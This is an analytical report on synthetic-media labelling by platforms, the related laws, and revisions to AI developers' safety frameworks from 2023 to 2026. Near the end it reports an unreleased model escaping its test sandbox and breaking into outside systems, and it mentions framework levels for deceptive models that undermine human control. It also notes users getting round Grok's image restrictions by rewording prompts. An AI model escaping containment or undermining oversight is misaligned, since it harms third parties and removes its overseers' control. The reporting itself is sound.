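Platforms have a good defence when the signals are gone, because they then have to rely on classifiers. The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes tests of commercial detectors and chatbots, which on the whole recognised real images better than fake ones. The testers ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen tools, according to Oman Observer. Mike Perkins, a professor at British University Vietnam who studies detectors, told the testers that no tool would ever be right every time and that detectors would struggle to keep up as generators improved.

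Mistaking real images for AI fakes also does harm. Early in the war between Israel and Hamas, some observers dismissed a picture of a charred body as an AI fake. Several experts thought it was probably real, but by then the doubts had spread. An official label from a platform would make such a mistake more convincing.

Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when most posts are genuine. Suppose Harbour, the invented video platform, receives a million videos, of which 100,000 are AI-made. Its classifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. Harbour would correctly label 80,000 AI videos, miss 20,000, and put an AI label on 18,000 genuine ones, so almost one label in five would be wrong. Harbour could require more certainty before adding a label, but it would then miss more AI videos.

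Human reviewers would not solve the problem. Rijsbosch and colleagues, who study AI content professionally, often needed considerable effort to judge a single post. They sometimes searched the internet or inspected the account, and still left 14 of the 500 posts unclear. No platform could spend that long on every upload. The researchers see YouTube's system as a possible solution because it applies labels automatically and lets creators correct them, although dishonest creators could abuse this option.

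This defence covers many of the 29 unlabelled deepfakes in the sample of posts in circulation, whose files may have had no signals left. It does not cover the ten uploads that went unlabelled despite an intact C2PA record, because the platform did not need to guess about those. Platforms also weaken the defence for the posts in circulation by stripping signals from files themselves. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that keeping the signals is already technically possible. This would not stop people from removing them on purpose, but platforms would have to rely on classifiers for fewer posts.

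## War footage, sexual images and legal duties: why rules tightened in 2026

X and Meta had cut back enforcement by early 2025, but in 2026 both made some of their rules on synthetic media stricter. Fake war footage spread widely that year, X's own AI tool produced many sexual images, and several new laws took effect. Any of these could explain a rule change that came soon after it, so the order of events and the companies' stated reasons help identify the cause.

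### A fake video of Haifa

On 13 June 2025 Israel launched air strikes on Iran, and Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities in return. Two days later a user in the Philippines posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings and smoke on a Facebook page that posed as a news source, under the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The video got more than 700,000 views, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*. There were plenty of clues that it was fake: unrealistic white birds flew through the picture, several commenters said it was AI, and the news agency AFP had debunked a very similar clip from TikTok.

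The Oversight Board's full ruling, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, describes how Meta's checks failed one after another. Six users reported the video nine times, but Meta's software never ranked it high enough for human review. A classifier queued it for fact-checkers the day it appeared, but they never got to it because Meta flags far more than they can review. The Board thought the added text might have stopped Meta's matching software from linking the video to the one AFP had rated, as a new caption had done with the looped Biden clip.

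Automatic labels could not have helped either, because they worked only on still images that carried metadata from an AI tool. A video got the ordinary "AI info" label only if the person posting it declared the use of AI or Meta's policy staff stepped in, and someone who passes off an invented attack as live news will not declare it. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply its two more prominent labels for the most deceptive media, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", and nobody had sent them the video. Meta had activated its crisis protocol for both countries but had not changed the models or thresholds used in its automated moderation.

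Meta examined the video only after a user appealed to the Board and the Board took the case. It then said the post broke no rule, noting that no outside partner had warned of a risk of violence. It also said too much time had passed for a label to be useful. When the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one for inflating engagement and one for its link to a disabled account. The page, which had 161,000 followers, disappeared along with the video. Until then it had been eligible to earn money through Stars, a Meta programme that lets viewers pay creators.

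On 10 March 2026 the Board ruled that the video's content did not require removal but that Meta should have given it a "High Risk AI" label. The post was gone by then. The Board's researchers had found several other versions on Meta's platforms weeks after the first, all unlabelled.

Some Board members thought a label was too weak in wartime, because Meta's high-risk labels do not reduce a post's reach. They wanted Meta to demote such posts or stop recommending them. The Board also reported that many of Meta's outside partners found the company less responsive, partly because its internal teams had lost capacity. The partners are unnamed, but their accounts are more direct evidence of how staff cuts affected enforcement than the 2023 headcounts are.

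### Seven recommendations and Meta's reply

The Board's other requests were advisory. Meta must respond publicly to the Board's recommendations within 60 days, and it did so on 8 May, the 59th day. Khaled Mansour, co-chair of the Board, reviewed the responses in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

| What the Board recommended | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
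| Review misinformation that risks violence without depending on outside partners to flag it | Already part of its work |
| Attach Content Credentials and hidden watermarks to the output of Meta's AI tools | Partly implemented |
| Show Content Credentials clearly wherever they are available | Partly implemented |
| Invest in better detection of AI audio, video and images | Partly implemented |
| Apply the two high-risk labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
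| Publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI content | Assessing feasibility |

As evidence that the measure was already in place, Meta cited lists of harmful claims that its staff and outside experts review before critical events. Mansour objected that such lists work only for crises that Meta can foresee. The objection is strong, because in the Haifa case Meta had relied on its partners' silence about a viral video that its own classifier had flagged.

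Outsiders can check the three "partly implemented" answers more easily, and the results so far are mixed. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' upload tests that September, Meta AI's files still had no C2PA record, but Instagram labelled at least five of the eight videos, so Meta's labelling was evidently no longer limited to still images. The Board may have contributed to this change, but so may the EU and Californian duties that began in August.

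The Board's main strength in this case was its ability to get answers. Meta ignored nine user reports but answered all of the Board's questions, and one set of questions led Meta to discover that the page's administrators were breaking its rules. The Board's decisions also contain the only detailed public description of how Meta's three labels work, although the Board had asked Meta in an earlier case to publish one itself.

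But the Board cannot make Meta change a policy, and the "assessing feasibility" category has no deadline. Mansour writes that a few earlier recommendations have stayed in it for more than two years. He also reports that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021 "in full or in part". That count is generous because it includes partial implementation, and the Board's verdict on Meta's 2024 labelling policy was generous too.

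### X stops paying for undisclosed war videos

A week before the Haifa ruling, X changed its rules on war footage. Fakes about new fighting with Iran were already spreading. Mansour describes invented scenes of missiles flattening Tel Aviv and skyscrapers collapsing in the United Arab Emirates. On 3 March 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that creators who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing this would lose their payments from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days. A second violation would exclude them permanently. X would identify such videos through Community Notes and through metadata or other signals from AI tools.

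The rule covers only AI-generated video of armed conflict. It excludes still images, videos of elections or disasters, and old footage with a false caption. It also affects only creators who receive payments from X, so it would not penalise an account run by a government at war. If the Haifa page had posted its video on X and belonged to the programme, it would have lost its income, but the rule would not have required X to remove or label the video.

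According to Mansour, wartime fakes serve as psychological operations for the warring parties and as a source of income for individual creators. X's rule addresses only the income. The rule is still worthwhile because X had been paying people partly for the attention their posts attracted, and fake missile strikes attract a lot of attention. The penalty also applies whether or not viewers were confused, a question that made X's satire exemption hard to apply to the Kamala Harris video.

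The war best explains the timing of X's rule, and Bier's stated reason was that people need authentic information in wartime. X also had a commercial interest in not being seen to pay for fakes. Advertisers may have shared that interest, but there is no good evidence that they asked for the rule. The law is a weaker explanation, because the DSA's duties on risk had applied to X since 2023, and a rule written to satisfy them would probably not have been limited to paid creators and war videos.

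### Grok and the sexual images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give Grok, X's own AI chatbot, a photograph of a real person and tell it to alter the image. Many asked it to undress women or children, or to put them in sexual poses. Grok produced more than 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, or more than two a second, and over 23,000 of them depicted children, according to Gadget Review's *EU Probe Targets Grok Over 3 Million Sexual Deepfakes*.

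The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated these totals by extrapolating from a sample of Grok's output. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 child abuse images, which is more certain than an extrapolation justifies. The true number could be somewhat lower or higher, but that would not change the overall picture much.

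X restricted Grok's image editing in steps. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted the company on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, as RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns* reports. X answered in time. It first said that paying subscribers could still edit images, then later restricted them too, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Around 14 and 15 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

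*X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* (Tsimitakis, 2026) describes reports that users could still get prohibited images after the new restrictions by rewording their prompts or using the separate Grok app. Indonesia, the Philippines and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok (The Express Tribune, 2026), and California opened an inquiry. On 26 January, the European Commission started an investigation under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The investigation also covers the use of Grok to power X's recommendations, according to *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (RPC, 2026).

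The effects of scandal and law are hard to separate here because regulators were using their legal powers in response to the public outcry. Their pressure probably mattered, since X at first kept the feature for paying customers but withdrew that exception within days of Ofcom's first contact. But no regulator had found a breach by then, and the Commission's formal investigation began too late to have caused the January restrictions. Commercial interest seems to have worked against restrictions. Vergnolle argues that safeguards were missing because the company put speed, edginess and market value first. She cites internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

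Neither investigation had produced a decision by early December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the British case as open. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. It had also covered X's separate duties to protect children from harmful content such as pornography. Sexual images of children remain part of the case because they are illegal content.

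By 3 December, more than ten months after opening its case, the Commission had not decided it. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports under the DSA and found that none mentioned Grok. One described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as low risk. She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. The Commission has yet to rule on this. The question matters for other companies too, because a company that can leave an AI tool out of its risk assessment can write an accurate report that omits its most dangerous product.

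X is also challenging an earlier €120 million DSA fine in court, with the support of the US government, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The Commission imposed that fine, which does not concern Grok, partly on the grounds that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

### What the law now requires

Some laws that apply to synthetic media bind the companies that build AI tools, some bind the people who use those tools, and others bind platforms.

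| Law | Who has to act | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU DSA, Article 35(1)(k) | Very large platforms | Reduce systemic risks; marking deepfakes is one listed measure | In force since August 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | AI developers | Mark output in a machine-readable form | In force; the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations and professionals that use AI | Disclose deepfakes | In force since 2 August |
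| EU AI Act, Article 5 | AI developers and users | No sexual images of identifiable people without consent, and no child abuse material | In force since 2 December |
| California AI Transparency Act | Developers of widely used AI tools | Hidden marks, an optional visible mark and a free detector | In force since 2 August; platform duties due in January 2027 |
| India's amended IT rules | Platforms and AI tools | Label synthetic media; large platforms must also check users' declarations | In force since 20 February |
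| US Take It Down Act | Platforms | Remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | Removal duty in force since 19 May |

Article 35 of the DSA requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the systemic risks they have identified. One measure, listed in point (k), is to use "prominent markings" to distinguish realistic generated or manipulated images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic, and to give users an easy way to declare such content. The wording does not mention AI, so it can include cheapfakes, which are made without it. A platform's measures "may include" those on the list but do not have to, so an unlabelled deepfake is not a breach in itself. The Commission would have to show that the platform's measures as a whole were inadequate for the risk.

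Article 50(2) of the AI Act is firmer and requires developers whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to make the output detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Tools that only assist with standard editing, or do not substantially alter the user's input, are exempt. Systems already on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

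Developers had promised the White House something similar in 2023, but the AI Act sets a deadline and a penalty, and it also covers text and weaker models. The phrase "technically feasible" still leaves room for argument about how much editing a mark must survive.

The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is meant to settle some of those arguments. The first draft, from December 2025, combined signed metadata with hidden watermarks on the grounds that no single technique was enough. Signing the code is optional, but companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 50 in some other way. Unlike the White House pledges, this voluntary commitment is backed by a legal duty.

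The fourth paragraph of Article 50 applies to "deployers", people and organisations that use an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. They must disclose deepfakes, but in obviously artistic or satirical works they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. If a rival's campaign uses AI to make a video of Ruth Calder, the invented candidate, hitting a police officer, the tool's developer must have built in a machine-readable mark, and the campaign must disclose that the video is a deepfake. If a private individual makes the same video for fun, the developer's duty still applies but the duty to disclose does not. Article 50 has no separate rule for a platform that only hosts the video, and any duty on the platform comes from the DSA. In both cases, the label that viewers see still depends largely on the platform's own rules.

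The new ban in Article 5 is aimed at so-called nudification tools. It also covers any system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", in the wording Jarovsky quotes, if the developer lacks reasonable safeguards against them. That describes a general image tool like Grok in early January 2026. A developer that has good safeguards, and corrects misuse when it learns of it, does not break the ban just because one user gets around them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

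Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed this new ban or should have enforced the laws it already had. The DSA's duty to assess risks applied to X before the scandal, and a prompt decision would have made that clear. But the DSA regulates platforms and other intermediaries, and some nudification tools are standalone apps. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports a similar limit in Britain, where Ofcom said the law restricts action against standalone chatbots. The European ban also covers standalone nudification tools, so it goes further than the DSA.

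The other laws divide duties between AI developers and platforms differently. California's applies to AI tools for images, video and audio with more than a million monthly users. From January 2027 it is also due to require large platforms to show users the provenance data they find in files, and to forbid them from knowingly stripping it. All the platforms in *The Washington Post*'s 2025 test had stripped that data. India puts more of the duty on platforms, which must ask users whether a post is synthetic and check the answer by technical means. The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including realistic AI fakes, and obliges platforms to remove them on request. It does not require AI labels.

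Most of these laws cannot be a response to the scandals of 2026, because legislators passed them earlier. The AI Act and the Californian law date from 2024, and the Take It Down Act from May 2025. Their deadlines happened to fall in the same year as the Grok affair. The exception is the nudification ban, which the EU added to the AI Act in 2026. Grok is the obvious explanation for the timing, though concern about such apps is older. The link is more direct in Britain, where SCL reports that the technology secretary responded to the affair by promising to bring powers against non-consensual intimate images into force urgently and to look at chatbots that the law did not cover. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures against intimate deepfakes in place.

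### Meta makes reach depend on labels

Some of the stricter labelling in 2026 began as a product feature. In May Instagram introduced an optional "AI creator" label for accounts that regularly use AI. Social Media Today reported that the label was meant to increase transparency and make wider use of AI easier. Instagram said at the time that the label would not affect how widely it recommended an account. At the end of August it began requiring accounts that feature an AI-generated person to carry an "AI-generated profile" label, and said it would stop recommending those that didn't, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. Instagram said people want to know when the person in a profile is not real.

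YouTube gave a similar reason for the more prominent labels it introduced in May, saying it had "heard consistently" from its users that they valued transparency about AI. This explanation is plausible, because a platform that wants people to keep making and watching AI content benefits if viewers still trust its other content. But companies also have reason to prefer it to admitting that a regulator forced them. X also tested an AI label, and TikTok introduced a detection tool in November. The approach of new legal duties could have prompted either step, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

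Meta made its broadest change on 2 December, when it extended compulsory labels to realistic images. It had previously given a picture of a person riding a bull as an example of content that needed no label, and had warned only that there "may be penalties" for omitting a required label. Meta told the Oversight Board that it imposed these penalties only for repeated failures, after its staff had escalated a case.

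Under the new rule, Meta can exclude a single post from Instagram's Explore page, Reels suggestions and feed recommendations if it detects realistic AI content without a label, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). The post may then reach only people who already follow the account. Creators can restore its eligibility by adding the label, or ask for a review if they think Meta is wrong. Accounts with several violations may lose recommendations altogether. Clearly stylised work and minimal AI edits need no label, and adding a label does not itself reduce a post's reach.

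The incentives are sensible for honest creators, who lose nothing by labelling their AI content and can correct the mistake if they forget. Someone who wants to deceive still has reason to stay silent, because Meta must detect the content before it can apply the penalty, and it concedes that it cannot label every AI post. If the Haifa page had posted its video after 2 December and Meta had detected it, the video could still have reached the page's 161,000 followers. With the ordinary label, it could have kept its full reach, which some Board members had objected to. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well. She points to realistic AI videos of child abuse that Meta failed to remove, and to Meta staff who told *The Guardian* that the company's push towards automated moderation was a "mess". Meta rejected that criticism and said its AI had helped.

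The content of Meta's December announcement fits the Oversight Board's advice better than it fits the legal duties. In March the Board had asked Meta to publish its penalties for failing to disclose AI, and in December Meta described some, though it did not say how many violations would make an account lose its recommendations. The timing does suggest a legal motive, since the AI Act's grace period ended the same day. But the duty that took effect then requires Meta to mark the output of its own AI tools, not to penalise users who leave out a label. The DSA and India's rules are closer to what Meta did, but both had already applied for months or years.

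Meta explained the change by saying that users find it increasingly hard to tell AI-generated media from authentic media. Product interest is the best-supported possible cause, because Meta had been moving in this direction since May, from an optional label to compulsory labels for AI personas and then for all realistic AI content. It also fits a company that sells AI tools and wants people to keep using them. Legal pressure may well have influenced the timing, but Meta did not say so. Nor did it cite advertisers, although creators who lose recommendations will often lose income.

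## How AI developers have kept and revised their safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have also made promises about much larger harms than a fake war video. Their frontier safety frameworks cover models that could help someone make a biological weapon, break into critical computer systems or speed up AI research until people lose control of it. The strictest promises, to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards weren't ready, were also the hardest to keep.

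### Sixteen signatures in Seoul

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given the agreed access in late April 2024.

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to a broader set of promises at a summit in Seoul, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below those thresholds, it was not to develop or release the model.

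Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit. The deadline therefore mattered mainly to the others. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published frameworks. The count was made at least seven months after the deadline, since METR's list includes a Google document from September 2025.

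Ten of the twelve companies on METR's list were among the original signatories in Seoul, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. Six original signatories are not on the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Some of them may have published something that METR did not count. xAI is on the list, but it had only a draft ready for the Paris summit.

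The signatories also chose their own thresholds, so a company could keep the Seoul promise by publishing a weak framework. How durable the promise was depends on what companies later did to their frameworks.

### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, contained one of the firmest promises. The 2025 version describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Its models at first needed only the second level, ASL-2, but a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon would need the stricter ASL-3.

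In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reported on how well it had followed its policy in the first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These failures were small, and outsiders could hardly have discovered them. But the company also relaxed the rule it had broken, requiring evaluations every six months instead of every three. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

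Version 2.0 introduced that change and several others. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research. It also revised an older threshold, for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own, so that crossing it would prompt more testing but no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the capabilities at the level it first chose did not justify ASL-3 safeguards.

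Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, added a threshold for help to states' weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company developed models at the level below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) discloses this in its change log and gives "unnecessary complexity" as the reason. But the company's web page for policy updates describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and doesn't mention the dropped promise. Anthropic's record is still far better than that of X, which announced that it had changed nothing after deleting labels from its rule, but readers have to know to check the change log.

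Anthropic lowered its ASL-3 security standard just before it first had to meet it. It published version 2.2 of its safety framework on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The earlier version had excused the company from protecting model weights against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

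Anthropic reasoned that a biological attack of the kind ASL-3 is meant to prevent would more likely begin with someone getting around the model's safeguards than with an employee stealing the model. This is plausible, but it was equally plausible when Anthropic wrote the stricter version.

### Anthropic stops promising to act alone

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its safety framework. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding standards are among the recommendations for the industry, for example that a developer of very capable models should make a strong argument that its models won't enable a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

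Anthropic argues that it faces a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the careless ones would determine the pace of AI development. The careful developer, it says, would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before having to choose between keeping it and protecting its market position.

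The argument has some force, because a pause by one company out of several might only delay its own models. But any developer could use it, and the company that benefits from it also judges how careless its rivals are. The new version is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic signed in Seoul, where the promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks had no exception for competition. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds.

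GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place promises it will not honour. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In its view, whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

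*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a post by a person who helped METR devise such policies in 2023. The first goal it lists for them was to create "forcing functions", rules that would make developers work urgently on safeguards because they could not train their next model without them. Anthropic now wants its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, to have this effect. But it describes the goals as "not hard commitments", so missing one would embarrass the company but would not stop a release.

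Anthropic did add a promise to issue a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the state of its safeguards. Anthropic (2026) presents the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company therefore committed to disclosing more, while weakening its promise about what it will do. GovAI considers the new documents valuable but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

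Anthropic has met some of the roadmap's goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026, before its deadline of 1 January 2027, though it judged the result itself.

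### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google adds manipulation

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* describes that version's thresholds for persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out on 15 April 2025, the day before OpenAI released o3. Version 2 tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is also missing from its separate list of five areas that need more research.

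When OpenAI left persuasion out of the risks its safety framework tracks, it said its usage rules and misuse investigations would deal with persuasion instead. The framework's new criteria also explain the omission, because an influence campaign that gradually changes opinions fits them badly. A tracked risk must be measurable, and its harm must be severe and either immediate or impossible to repair. "Severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

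The old framework had committed OpenAI to assess a model's persuasiveness before release, while an investigation starts only after someone has misused the model. This reversal concerned the risk closest to the one that platforms' rules on synthetic media address. A company that makes convincing fakes of candidates easier to produce might also make the accompanying text more persuasive.

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, published on 22 September 2025. Critical Capability Levels are the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without added safeguards. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, the new level covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

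In May 2026 OpenAI returned to the subject in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, among four categories of risk. The company wrote this framework to comply with laws, and the four categories match those in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, which OpenAI calls "exploratory", so there is no manipulation threshold that a model could be shown to have crossed. OpenAI still argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

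Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework, and its *Frontier Safety* lists four versions. The company published version 2.0 a week before the Paris summit, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported, and added methods for dealing with models that deceive people. But some of the additions commit the company to little. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.0's levels for misaligned models (models that might undermine human control) are "intended for illustration only", and the company does not use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

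Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, raised the security standard for models that people could misuse and covered insider threats, which Anthropic had partly excluded a year earlier. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judges the update an improvement but finds the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement.

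| Change | Old obligation | New obligation | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluation every three months | Every six months | Reversal (narrowed) |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level in advance | Reconsider all thresholds when safeguards rise | Reversal (withdrawn) |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Track persuasion | Persuasion in neither list | Reversal (withdrawn) |
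| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Exclude only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state | Reversal (narrowed) |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | No level for manipulation | A Critical Capability Level | Strengthening |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Industry-wide recommendations, company goals and regular Risk Reports | Reversal (withdrawn), with stronger reporting |
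| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Lower security standard for misuse risks | Also protect against insiders and well-resourced groups | Strengthening |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | No power for its oversight trust to demand outside review | The trust can request one | Strengthening |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted Risk Reports for all staff with regular clearance | For at least 200 employees | Reversal (narrowed) |

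The rows in the table differ greatly in importance. Anthropic's withdrawal of its central promise matters more than all its smaller changes combined, and the table leaves out many minor edits.

### What a developer owes when rivals are careless

All three companies' frameworks take competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI's 2025 version has a section on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to that already posed by rivals' models. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

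In version 2.0 of its safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others did. TikTok had attached a similar condition to its fact-checking commitments in the EU.

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy gives more detail on when the company will delay development. If it has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development.

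Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic has a close rival with weak safeguards, the situation its argument about collective action describes. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, would also have to approve a Risk Report that relied heavily on comparisons with competitors. This requirement makes it harder to use rivals as an excuse, but the approval still takes place inside the company.

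Both delays also depend on evidence about models that other companies keep secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which case applies. Outsiders would know even less, so these conditional promises are very hard to verify.

OpenAI now makes much the same argument about competition, and neither company expects promises by individual developers to be enough. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which the company argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI called for thresholds that all leading developers would share, but did not say where to set them or how a company would pass the first check.

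### Reports that came late

Many developers release a model with a system card or model card, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. Outsiders need these reports to see whether a company applied its framework. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

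Google could say that its first release was a test version, and OpenAI could say that a weaker model needed less scrutiny. Each explanation depends on a definition that the company controls. People were using Gemini 2.5 Pro before they could read its test report, which would have been most useful during that time.

### Safeguards switched on as a precaution

Developers have also kept promises when it was inconvenient. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. These included programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, which use computing power and can block legitimate research. Anthropic had just loosened the security standard, but it still applied a strict reading of when the standard was required.

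Anthropic handled a later doubt similarly. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted in February 2026 that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it released Opus 4.5.

OpenAI also adopted precautionary assumptions. In December 2025, according to Coulton (2025, *OpenAI*), it began planning as though its new models could reach the "High" level of risk, and it strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks. Its Frontier Governance Framework says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

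This approach burdens the company but benefits the public, because tests can easily underestimate what a model can do. It also makes thresholds harder to evade by arguing over inconclusive results, although the company still decides how much doubt is enough.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The framework's hardest test came in August 2026. During internal cybersecurity testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into external systems, including those of the AI model host Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Separately, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

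At that level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 18 August OpenAI announced a partial halt. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks in models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

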